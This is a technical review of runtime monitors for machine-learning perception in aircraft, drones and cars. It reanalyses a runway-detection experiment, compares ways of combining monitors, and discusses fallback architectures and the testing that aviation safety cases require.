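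A classifier can also have low confidence on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. Output-based scores barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. An alarm on such a photograph is a mistake for OOD detection but may well be correct for error detection, since a classifier is more likely to choose the wrong label when its confidence is low. This helps to explain why softmax confidence can be a mediocre OOD detector and still be hard to beat at detecting errors.

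Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, the researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score. They call this gap irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might narrow it. A real monitor does worse because it has no unfamiliar examples from which to learn which features matter. The features that best revealed one collection of unfamiliar images often made another harder to detect.

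Handling covariate shift also conflicts with detecting it. Developers want a runway detector to work in haze, so they try to make its features insensitive to haze. The better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from those features that haze is present. In one test, training a classifier to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar images, a common way to improve OOD detection, lowered its accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. The researchers advise developers to decide whether the model should handle a shift or detect it.

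This supports the rule of Dario and colleagues that an OOD monitor should read only the input. But following this rule does not solve the whole problem, as an example from Li, Lu and colleagues shows. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A monitor with a perfect model of the familiar numbers rejects those far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A monitor that rejects only high numbers reaches 0.92, but only because its designer knew where the unfamiliar numbers would be.

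### The case for rejecting untested conditions

Measuring error detection directly requires examples of errors, and developers can label only the images they have. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that some data are too rare, expensive or dangerous to collect, and that nobody can anticipate every event in an open environment. For example, the training data for a car's sign detector may include only a handful of images of a rare sign. The developers' safety claim covers conditions that include this sign, but they have little evidence about how the detector will handle it.

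A few correct answers do not provide that evidence. If a model reads $n$ independent images from a new condition without a mistake, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model is correct on all 10 independent test images from an unfamiliar condition, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate in that condition is 26%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 images with no errors. With no images, the data place no limit on the error rate. For example, a runway detector that has learned to follow the dark outline of the asphalt may find its first snowy runway because the snow happened to have melted off the asphalt. An error-based score would count a monitor's rejection of that image as a false alarm. But the detector's correct answer was partly luck, so a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, cannot rely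 on it.

Valentin and colleagues use similar reasoning to define "out-of-model-scope". They would discard any prediction made without the features the network has been shown to rely on, even if it happened to be correct.

Dario and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2022 critique, accept that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. They still treat unfamiliar inputs as a separate threat, because gaps in the training data may make the model fragile on them. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues repeat the critique but add that a monitor may catch errors better under one threat than another. They therefore want developers to test monitors against every threat that the safety analysis identifies. The 2022 paper had already recommended including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection.

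The argument from missing evidence applies only to conditions that nobody has tested, and brightness is easy to test. Developers who find that their model is accurate enough at double brightness can accept such images, however unusual they are compared with the training data. They would then set the boundary according to the tests the model has passed instead of the spread of its training images.

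Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors face the same shortage of examples, because their developers can test them only on unfamiliar images that someone thought to collect. The argument is therefore a reason to reject inputs from untested conditions, but not evidence that any particular monitor can recognise them.

### Two ways to count the same alarm

The experiments with the perfect detector show that a monitor can succeed at OOD detection and still miss many errors, so anyone who claims that a monitor catches errors has to count them.

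The monitor's purpose determines whether it should also reject unfamiliar images that the model gets right. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, a perfect OOD monitor rejected 150, and the model had misread 45 of them. All 150 rejections were correct if the monitor is meant to keep the model within the conditions for which developers have evidence, but only 30% were correct if it is meant to stop wrong outputs.

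For a landing aircraft with a good fallback, such as a pilot ready to take over, the second purpose may justify those 105 lost outputs. For a drone whose only alternative is to open a parachute over a road, rejecting a correct output just because the scene is unfamiliar could cause harm. Developers can report both counts, but before setting the monitor's threshold they have to decide which one it must satisfy.

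## Three monitors in series: the runway-detection experiment

To test their classification, Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for the same runway detector and measured how many errors the monitors caught alone, in pairs and together. They conclude that the three kinds complement one another. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, mainly because two of the monitors rejected correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones.

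### The detector and its monitors

The detector is YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a widely used object detector, and is fast enough for real-time use. The researchers trained a ready-trained copy for 20 more passes over 6,410 images from inside the ODD. The images come from LARD, a public collection of simulated approaches made with Google Earth.

Each of the 2,212 test images contains exactly one runway. The researchers did not filter the test set, so some images lie outside the ODD. The detector reports a box only if its confidence is at least 0.695. It counts as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports a box that overlaps the runway too little.

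Each monitor is a simple example of its kind:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a landing cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), within 4° of the centre line, and on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°. Roll and yaw may reach 10° either way, and pitch may range from level to 8° nose-down.
- The OOD monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or edge amount is outside the range learned from the training images.
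- The OMS monitor draws boxes around the logits that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejects an image if the logits behind a reported runway fall outside them.

The sideways limit is about 390 metres at the far end of the cone but only 10 metres at the near end. The ODD monitor read the aircraft's position from the simulator's records, so the position was always correct, whereas a real aircraft might lose GPS.

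### Why the order is ODD, OOD, OMS

The monitors run in series, so an image that fails one check goes no further. The system uses the detector's output only if all three monitors accept the image. The OMS monitor comes last because it needs the detector's logits. The ODD check comes before the OOD check because the framework places the in-distribution region inside the ODD, so it makes sense to test for the larger region first.

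The order of the monitors does not change which images the system accepts, because each monitor can reject an image on its own. It does affect the amount of computing, since the first two monitors rejected 35% of the normal test images before the detector ran. It also affects which monitor is credited with catching an error that several would have caught. Order would matter more if developers fitted the OMS monitor only to images that had passed the other two.

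### Results on normal images

The safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in this table come from the paper. The last three columns follow from those figures but do not appear in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
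| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the detector's errors, but they also rejected 39% of its correct outputs. As a result, the error rate fell only slightly, from 20.2% for all outputs to 17.7% for accepted ones. The ODD and OMS monitors achieved practically the same error rate without the OOD monitor and rejected far fewer correct outputs.

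The detector's published recall and unmonitored hazard are inconsistent. The recall was 0.781, so the detector missed 21.9% of the runways. With one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images should count as wrong, but the unmonitored hazard is 20.2%. The researchers may have calculated the two figures with different settings. The difference is about 38 images and should not much affect the comparison between monitors.

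The detector's precision and recall also help explain why the OMS monitor missed so many errors. A precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781 imply about 0.90 reported boxes per image, so at least one image in ten had none. Those images account for roughly half of all errors. The OMS monitor examines the logits behind each reported runway, so it probably had nothing to examine in those images. It may have caught about 40% of the errors it could examine.

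### Testing the claim of complementarity

Dario and colleagues base their claim on the safety gains, which they say nearly add up when the monitors work together. The three separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain was 0.097, about three quarters of that. If the monitors had caught entirely different errors, together they would have caught 63% of the total instead of 48%.

*Statistical independence* is a useful standard of comparison. Two monitors are independent on the detector's errors if knowing that one rejected an error does not change the probability that the other rejected it too. Three independent monitors with the rejection rates in the table would catch

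$$1-(1-0.228)(1-0.203)(1-0.198) \approx 0.51$$

or 51% of the errors. The real monitors caught slightly fewer, so their catches overlapped slightly more than independence predicts. The difference is only about a dozen images from 79 runways, which is too few to show that the monitors share a weakness.

Near-independence is weak evidence that the monitors address different threats, because random rejection would produce it too. Three monitors that each rejected a random fifth of the images would together catch 49% of the errors. Their combined safety gain would be well above that of any single monitor, but they would be useless because they would also reject 49% of the correct outputs.

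A better test is whether a monitor catches more errors than random rejection would. Together, the three monitors rejected about 900 images, including about 215 errors. Random rejection of as many images would have caught about 180, some 30 fewer. The OMS monitor alone rejected about 235 images and caught some 40 more errors than chance. Adding the other two monitors therefore led to many more rejections without helping to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

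The published figures also reveal how often each monitor was the only one to reject an image. Subtracting the results for two monitors from the results for all three leaves the images that only the third rejected. For example, the OOD monitor alone rejected 0.097 − 0.074 = 0.023 of all images as errors, and 0.311 − 0.203 = 0.108 as correct outputs. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Monitors that rejected the image | Share of all images | Error rate among these images |
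|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18% |
| OOD only | 13% | 18% |
| ODD only | 14% | 19% |
| Two or three | 8% | 30% |
| OMS only | 6% | 39% |

On normal images, the detector was wrong as often when only the OOD monitor raised an alarm as when all three monitors accepted the image, so an OOD alarm alone gave no information about whether the detector was right. Errors were roughly twice as likely when only the OMS monitor raised an alarm, but most of its alarms were still false.

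The researchers say that the availability of current monitors is too low for safety-critical use, and that the framework will be fully validated only once each type of monitor performs well. They also tested only one simple design of each kind, so the experiment cannot show that ODD or OOD monitors in general fail to pick out errors. Fitting the OOD monitor's limits better to the new runways could have removed many false alarms.

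### Correct outputs outside the landing cone

The ODD monitor's results should be read differently because it is meant to enforce a specification, not to predict errors. The researchers count each correct output outside the cone as a loss, and these losses make up about half of the total loss of availability. On images inside the cone, the OOD and OMS monitors together caught 33% of the errors and rejected 24% of the correct outputs.

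The detector was wrong on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% of images inside it, a difference small enough to be chance, so the edge of the cone did not mark where the detector began to fail. The person detector on the German Aerospace Center's drone had benefited much more from its ODD limits, but half of that drone's test flights deliberately broke at least one limit, often by a wide margin.

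Work on the second version of LARD supports the view that detectors often operate beyond their specified limits. Bougacha and colleagues found that the original landing cone produced unrealistic approaches and redefined it. Their new ODD allows up to 30° of roll at distances beyond 4.5 kilometres, where the older cone allowed 10°. An aircraft banking at 20° from 5 kilometres away would therefore exceed the old roll limit but not the new one.

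They also defined a band just outside the new ODD, where at least one quantity exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained to find only runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band. A second detector, trained to find runways in the band as well, found 7,808. Both counts use the scoring most favourable to the detector. An ODD monitor would have rejected all of these detections.

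This does not make the ODD monitor's rejections wrong, but developers can widen the ODD if they have tested the detector in the outer band and are satisfied with the results.

### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images with changes in brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise, each at three levels of severity. The alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position or attitude, so the ODD monitor's output would have been the same as before, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors.

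The table shows some of the results. The rejection rates follow from the published safety gains and availability costs.

| Images | Hazard without a monitor | OOD: errors rejected | OOD: correct outputs rejected | OMS: errors rejected | OMS: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Mild fog | 0.242 | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
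| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong brightness | 0.605 | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Strong defocus blur | 0.616 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The OOD monitor recognised most of the severe corruptions. It rejected every image with strong noise, which removed the whole hazard but left the system with no output. That is reasonable when the detector is wrong on 82% of the images. Under strong fog, however, the detector was still right 71% of the time, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct outputs. The researchers accept this loss because such conditions are relatively rare. In fog, the OOD monitor also partly made up for the ODD monitor's lack of a weather check.

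Under medium frosted blur, the hazard nearly doubled, to 0.386, but the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. The monitor relies on four image statistics: overall brightness, colour, contrast and number of edges. A corruption can leave all four within their normal ranges and still harm the detector badly.

Within any one condition, the OOD monitor was little better than chance at separating wrong outputs from correct ones. It is better at separating one condition from another, which shows when a test mixes conditions. Suppose one image in twenty has strong noise and the rest are normal. The detector is then wrong on 23.3% of all images. The OOD monitor catches 34% of these errors and the OMS monitor 17%, although they did equally well on normal images alone. This is better evidence that the monitors complement each other than the first experiment provides,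 but the size of the benefit depends on how often severe corruption occurs.

Under most corruptions, the OMS monitor caught few of the additional errors. Strong noise raised the hazard by 0.614 but the monitor's safety gain by only 0.007, about 1% of the added hazard. The monitor did better under strong brightness, where its safety gain rose by 41% of the added hazard.

The share of all errors that the monitor caught fell clearly only under noise and, to a lesser extent, under the milder levels of frosted blur. Its false alarms are more worrying. Under strong defocus blur, it rejected 40% of the correct outputs but only 21% of the wrong ones, so rejecting images at random would have been better.

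Dario and colleagues attribute the weakness to the monitor's dependence on the detector. Missing detections may be another cause. Every correct output in this test includes a reported runway, which the monitor can examine and reject. If noise makes the detector report nothing, the output is wrong, but the monitor may have no logits to examine. That would explain why, under strong noise, the monitor rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones.

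Under severe corruption, combining the two monitors helped little because the OOD monitor had already rejected nearly everything. Under medium frosted blur, adding the OMS monitor raised the combined safety gain from 0.060 to 0.112. However, the OMS monitor rejected 16% of the remaining errors and 17% of the remaining correct outputs, which is no better than chance, so the increase does not show that the monitors complement each other as the framework predicts.

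### Series and voting

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude in their survey that no single monitor can address every risk, and they recommend combining several. One way is a series, in which any one monitor can reject an image, a rule that stays the same if the monitors run side by side. Another is a *vote*, in which several monitors must agree before the system rejects an image. A third is to merge the monitors' scores into one number and set a single threshold on it.

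*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules using seven networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had the same nearest-neighbour detector, set to reject 5% of ordinary photographs. The unfamiliar images came from five other collections.

| Rule | Ordinary images accepted | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 95.0% | 11.1% |
| Any detector may reject | 69.9% | 0.2% |
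| Any detector may reject, with stricter thresholds | 95.1% | 5.7% |
| At least half must reject | 99.98% | 12.1% |
| Adaptive rule proposed in the paper | 94.9% | 3.3% |

When any one of the seven detectors could reject an image, the system missed almost no unfamiliar images but rejected 30% of ordinary ones. A vote among the detectors nearly eliminated false alarms but missed slightly more unfamiliar images than the best single detector. In the third row, each detector's false-alarm limit was one seventh of 5%, which kept the total false-alarm rate near 5% and still halved the misses compared with the best single detector.

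The runway researchers could similarly have decided how many false alarms the whole system could tolerate and divided that number between the OOD and OMS monitors. An ODD limit is different because developers should not relax a safety limit merely to reduce alarms.

The results also show that monitors can raise false alarms independently and still tend to miss the same inputs. If the seven detectors' false alarms were independent, all seven would accept $0.95^7 = 69.8\%$ of ordinary images, and the measured figure was 69.9%. On images of house numbers, the separate miss rates ranged from 2.4% to 35%, and their product is about 3 in a million. All seven detectors missed 0.16% of these images, or 1,600 in a million. A safety argument that multiplied the separate miss rates would have underestimated the joint miss rate by a factor of about 500.

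Voting suits detectors that look for the same threat, such as these seven. It suits the three runway monitors less well, because an image can violate the ODD while looking normal to the other two checks. The published figures make it possible to calculate what a vote would have done. If $G$ is the safety gain of a combination in series, the gain when at least two of three monitors must reject an image is

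$$G_{\text{vote}} = G_{\text{ODD,OOD}} + G_{\text{ODD,OMS}} + G_{\text{OOD,OMS}} - 2\,G_{\text{all}}$$

An image that only one monitor rejects is counted in two of the pairs, and the last term cancels both counts. An image that two or three monitors reject is counted in all three pairs, and one count remains after the subtraction. The vote's safety gain is therefore 0.074 + 0.074 + 0.071 − 0.194 = 0.025, or 12% of the errors. The same formula gives an availability cost of 0.058. A vote would have been a poor choice here, because the OMS monitor alone had a much higher safety gain, 0.040, at a similar availability cost of 0.066.

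### Merged scores and learned combinations

Vetoes and votes use only each monitor's final decision, so they treat a borderline alarm like an extreme one. A merged score can take the difference into account, but the separate scores first need a common scale. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, convert each of 14 detectors' scores to a *p-value*, the share of ordinary images with a score at least as unusual. They then merge the values with Fisher's method:

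$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

A small p-value from any detector raises $F$ sharply, and several moderately small values can do the same. On an ImageNet classifier, the merged score had an average AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector. The merged score also ranked among the top four methods on all eight test collections, whereas each single detector did much worse on some of them.

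Dependence between detectors affects the threshold. $F$ exceeds 12.6 for 5% of ordinary images if the three p-values are independent, but for 12% if they are always equal, because the formula then counts the same evidence three times. Dadalto and colleagues correct for this with Brown's method, which measures how much $F$ varies on ordinary images and adjusts the threshold to match. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but does not make the detectors better at telling images apart.

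Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, examined 28 detector scores and found that combining more than four brought no clear improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Some scores contain complementary information, while others are largely redundant. The best combination they report raised AUROC from 93.3% to 96.8% for images very different from CIFAR-10, but only from 90.7% to 91.1% for similar ones. They chose the combinations using some of the unfamiliar images from each benchmark, so a developer without such images might choose less well. When they used substitute image collections instead, many of the resulting combinations still outperformed single detectors.

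Detectors can also differ in the network they use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) adds up three ImageNet networks' scores, which share a scale by design, and reports an AUROC of 96.4%, higher than for any of the networks alone. By contrast, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines two checks on the activations of a single network, so both share that network's blind spots.

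A *learned combiner* uses past errors to decide how much weight to give each monitor. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one by Hacker and co-authors for traffic-sign recognition. Several monitors examine the network's confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the image, and the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. Another model then uses their results to predict whether the network is likely to fail.

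Such a combiner could have improved the runway system's trade-off between safety and availability. However, if it were trained on the normal test images, it would give most weight to the OMS monitor, whose alarms were the most informative, and little to the OOD monitor. It would then perform poorly under strong noise, when the OOD monitor is the one that works. To avoid this, developers would have to include corrupted images in the training data in realistic proportions, which they rarely know beforehand.

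The combiner would also learn to accept images that the ODD monitor rejects, because the detector is nearly as accurate outside the cone as inside it. That would defeat the purpose of specifying an ODD. Developers can avoid this by keeping the ODD check as a veto and merging only the OOD and OMS scores. The limits on position and attitude would then remain explicit rules that an engineer can verify, and the learned part would apply only to images from inside the cone.

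## What happens after an alarm, and what a monitor adds to a safety case

An alarm prevents an accident only if the system has something safer to do than follow the model. The factory robot's rule already included a response, which was to brake. Aircraft and cars have more options, and the best one depends on their speed, surroundings and the time left.

### Stopping, handing over and repairing

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it suits a robot in a factory or an aircraft on a taxiway. A system can also hand control to a person, switch to a simpler controller, take the missing information from another sensor, or repair the model's input or output and continue.

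Handing over to a person works best when that person is already in control. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes a visual landing aid that disables its own output when it detects an OOD image or high uncertainty, and the pilot then lands without it. The same paper describes an experimental Boeing system that taxis the aircraft by itself, while the crew member who would normally steer watches and can disconnect it. EASA warns that people will come to rely on such systems without fully understanding their limits, which makes mistakes more likely when a system fails. EASA therefore expects the system to report what went wrong and how this affects the output, and to offer a backup procedure where one exists.

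Repairing the input, for example by filtering out sensor noise, helps only if the information is still in the image. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, repair the output instead. Their cruise-control system uses networks to estimate the distance to the car ahead and the car's position in its lane. Another network, trained on recorded data, predicts the range of situations that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the estimated gap is 40 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 28 to 45, the controller acts as if the gap were 28.

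The researchers tested this on 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had broken its safety limits. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of them and took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the range predicted by the additional network did not always contain the true situation.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which one controls the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a small rover and a motor-driven pendulum that must balance upright.

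In the pendulum example, the simple controller can recover the pole only from certain states, known as its *region of attraction*, so the monitor has to switch to it before the pole leaves that region. Suppose the controller can recover the pole from any angle up to 20°, the pole can tip at up to 100° per second, and switching takes 0.03 seconds. The pole can move up to 3° during the switch, so the monitor has to start the switch by 17°.

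Giving control back needs a lower limit. If the monitor returned control as soon as the pole was below 17°, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternation can make the system unstable. Designers can avoid this by making the monitor wait until the pole is well inside the region, say below 5°.

The design also addresses a weakness of the German Aerospace Center's drone, whose detector and monitor shared a computer and could crash together. Nesti and colleagues also use a single chip, but they divide it into two isolated parts. The network runs in one part, while the monitor and the simple controller run in the other and can take over if the network crashes or responds too late. A failure of the chip itself would still stop both parts.

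ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, uses the same pattern to contain any "complex function" that engineers cannot fully verify. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes this as commercially attractive because, if the FAA accepts the monitor and its surrounding architecture, a manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole drone. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related technique, control barrier functions, to an F-16 jet. These functions restrict commands to keep the aircraft within a safe set of states.

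Earlier Simplex designs for perception could override the driving software only by stopping the car. In *Synergistic Simplex*, when a plan breaks the safety layer's limits, the layer first sends those limits back to the driving software and requests a new plan. It applies its own safe action only if the new plan also breaks the limits. The researchers prove that the final action is always safe, provided that the checks never approve an unsafe action, that the safety layer is working within its stated limits, and that the car always has at least one safe action available, which is the hardest condition to meet in traffic.

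### The taxiing demonstration

Boeing's TaxiNet, the network that shadows and skid marks confused in the tests described earlier, takes a camera image and returns the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

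Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, placed a network with the same task inside the ASTM pattern. Three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centre line independently of the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Conventional vision software | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
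| Inertial sensors | Add up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

The order reflects how errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second shifts the estimated position by 6 metres in a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts it by 18 metres in the same time. The system therefore uses the vision software to correct the GPS estimate.

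Even if these monitors can locate the aircraft, the network is still needed, because keeping within 1.5 metres of a line takes much more precision than staying on the pavement. On a runway 45 metres wide, an estimate that is wrong by 5 metres is too inaccurate for steering but can still show that the aircraft is heading for the edge.

The system then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume after slowing or stopping.

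The researchers created failures by training one network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, and training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These staged failures show that the mechanism works but don't provide a failure rate. Cofer also asked whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS is usually available.

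### The time budget

A correct alarm is useless if it leaves too little time to respond. The system needs

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

where $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is the time until the system would reach the hazard if nothing changed. For steady braking, the manoeuvre counts for only half its duration, $v/2a$, because a braking vehicle covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed.

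Suppose a network's error turns a taxiing aircraft 6° away from the centre line, with 10 metres of pavement remaining on that side. The aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

| | At 15 m/s | At 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Switching | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking, $v/2a$ | 3.75 s | 1.25 s |
| Total | 5.25 s | 2.75 s |
| Time to the edge | 6.4 s | 19.1 s |

At the higher speed, the aircraft stops with about a second to spare. It would leave the pavement if the monitor waited for several alarms in a row and took 2.5 seconds to detect the problem. At the lower speed, the aircraft has 16 seconds to spare. Cofer's "slow" command uses the extra time to let the network and the monitors improve their estimates, and it avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

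When a person has to respond to the alarm, their reaction time adds to the delay. For example, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on a 3° slope descends 3.7 metres every second. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the aircraft sinks another 10 metres before it climbs, the alarm has to come at least 21 metres above the ground.

The budget can also limit the vehicle's speed. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ only if the obstacle is at least $kx + b$ high, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.3$ metres, for example, it would be guaranteed to detect a 1-metre obstacle up to 35 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance only if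 it is travelling at 64 kilometres per hour or less. At higher speeds, the car would have to rely on the network to detect such obstacles in time.

### When rejection is dangerous

Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid a collision may cause one. An aircraft low on fuel cannot keep aborting its landings, and a drone that rejects its only safe landing site may come down on a road.

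Let $q$ be the probability that the model is wrong when the monitor raises an alarm, $H$ the harm from acting on a wrong output, and $F$ the harm from the fallback. Rejecting the output reduces the expected harm only if

$$qH > F$$

In the runway experiment, the detector was wrong in 39% of the cases where only the OMS monitor raised an alarm. Switching to the fallback after such an alarm makes sense if a wrong output is at least 2.6 times as harmful as the fallback. If only 7% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example of a model that is wrong on one image in a hundred, a wrong output has to be at least 14 times as harmful to justify switching.

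A graded response lowers $F$. A car can slow down, increase its distance from the car in front and look for a hard shoulder, just as the taxiing aircraft slows before it halts. The system may not need to interrupt its task. When an input lies outside the learned component's ODD but the whole system is still within its own operational domain, EASA expects the designer to provide a way to keep delivering the intended function. The German drone at 80 metres can keep flying without relying on its person detector. Outside the system's operational domain, the intended function is no longer possible, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

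### The rate of undetected errors

If the model is wrong in a share $p$ of uses and the monitor catches a share $c$ of those errors, the rate of undetected errors is

$$p(1-c)$$

In the runway experiment, $p$ was 0.202 and $c$ was 0.48 for all three monitors together, which gives the residual hazard of 0.105.

A safety case also has to include the fallback. If $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $b$ is the probability that the fallback ends in an accident, and if every undetected error causes an accident, the total accident rate is

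$$p(1-c) + b\,[\,pc + a(1-p)\,]$$

The table takes $p$ and $b$ as one in a thousand and counts accidents per 100,000 uses:

| Monitor | Accidents from undetected errors | Accidents from fallbacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| $c$ = 90%, $a$ = 5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| $c$ = 99%, $a$ = 20% | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The stricter monitor misses a tenth as many errors but causes more accidents overall, because it triggers the fallback four times as often.

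The value of $c$ has to come from the errors this particular model makes in operation. The OOD monitor for the runway detector caught every error under strong artificial noise, but only 20% on normal images. A developer who put the figure for noisy images into the formula would calculate a rate of zero.

Retraining can change $c$ as well, because a new network may make different errors. Studies of TaxiNet differ on what causes its errors. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* left tyre marks out of its simulations because they had a negligible effect on the network. A year later, Torfah and colleagues found that skid marks often led the aircraft off the runway. The networks or the marks may have differed between the studies. A monitor tested only against the errors in one study might miss those in the other.

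### How much testing a small number needs

After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $r = 1-0.05^{1/n}$, the same formula as for untested conditions. For large $n$, this is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a thousand landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a thousand. Consecutive frames are not independent trials, so a landing filmed in 1,200 frames is closer to one trial than to 1,200.

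Aviation sets stricter targets for more serious failures. It also gives each part of a system a *development assurance level*, with A the most demanding. The usual scale for large aeroplanes is:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
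| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to reach the last figure.

Splitting the problem between model and monitor does not by itself reduce the testing needed to show a low rate of undetected errors. To show a rate of one in a million uses, developers could show that the model errs once in a thousand uses and that the monitor misses one error in a thousand. By the rule of three, the second claim requires the monitor to catch 3,000 errors in a row. A model that errs once in a thousand uses takes three million uses to produce that many errors, and three million uses without an undetected error would have shown the one-in-a-million rate directly.

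Developers save time only if they can produce errors faster, for example by simulating difficult conditions. They then have to argue that the simulated errors resemble the real ones. With a conventional monitor, they can instead analyze its design to support a claim about $c$ for the conditions it covers, without observing thousands of errors.

### What European regulators expect

EASA's concept paper explains that aviation authorities rely on a disciplined development process to make software errors sufficiently unlikely. They do not usually calculate a failure rate for software, because they treat only hardware as failing at random. When the safety assessment of a learned component needs numbers, EASA expects performance tests to give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs.

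It also expects developers to build several kinds of monitoring into the system. These do not match the 2026 classification exactly:

| What the system should monitor | Closest kind of monitor |
|---|---|
| Whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | ODD and OOD |
| Whether outputs stay within specified performance limits | OMS |
| Whether confidence in the outputs reaches a specified level | OMS |

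The system should record the results of all these checks. EASA considers input checks relatively simple when the input is a few measurements but much harder when it is an image, and it suggests using an OOD detector for images. In EASA's landing aid example, the developers used ODIN, an OMS method in the 2026 classification, to check how well their data covered the operating conditions.

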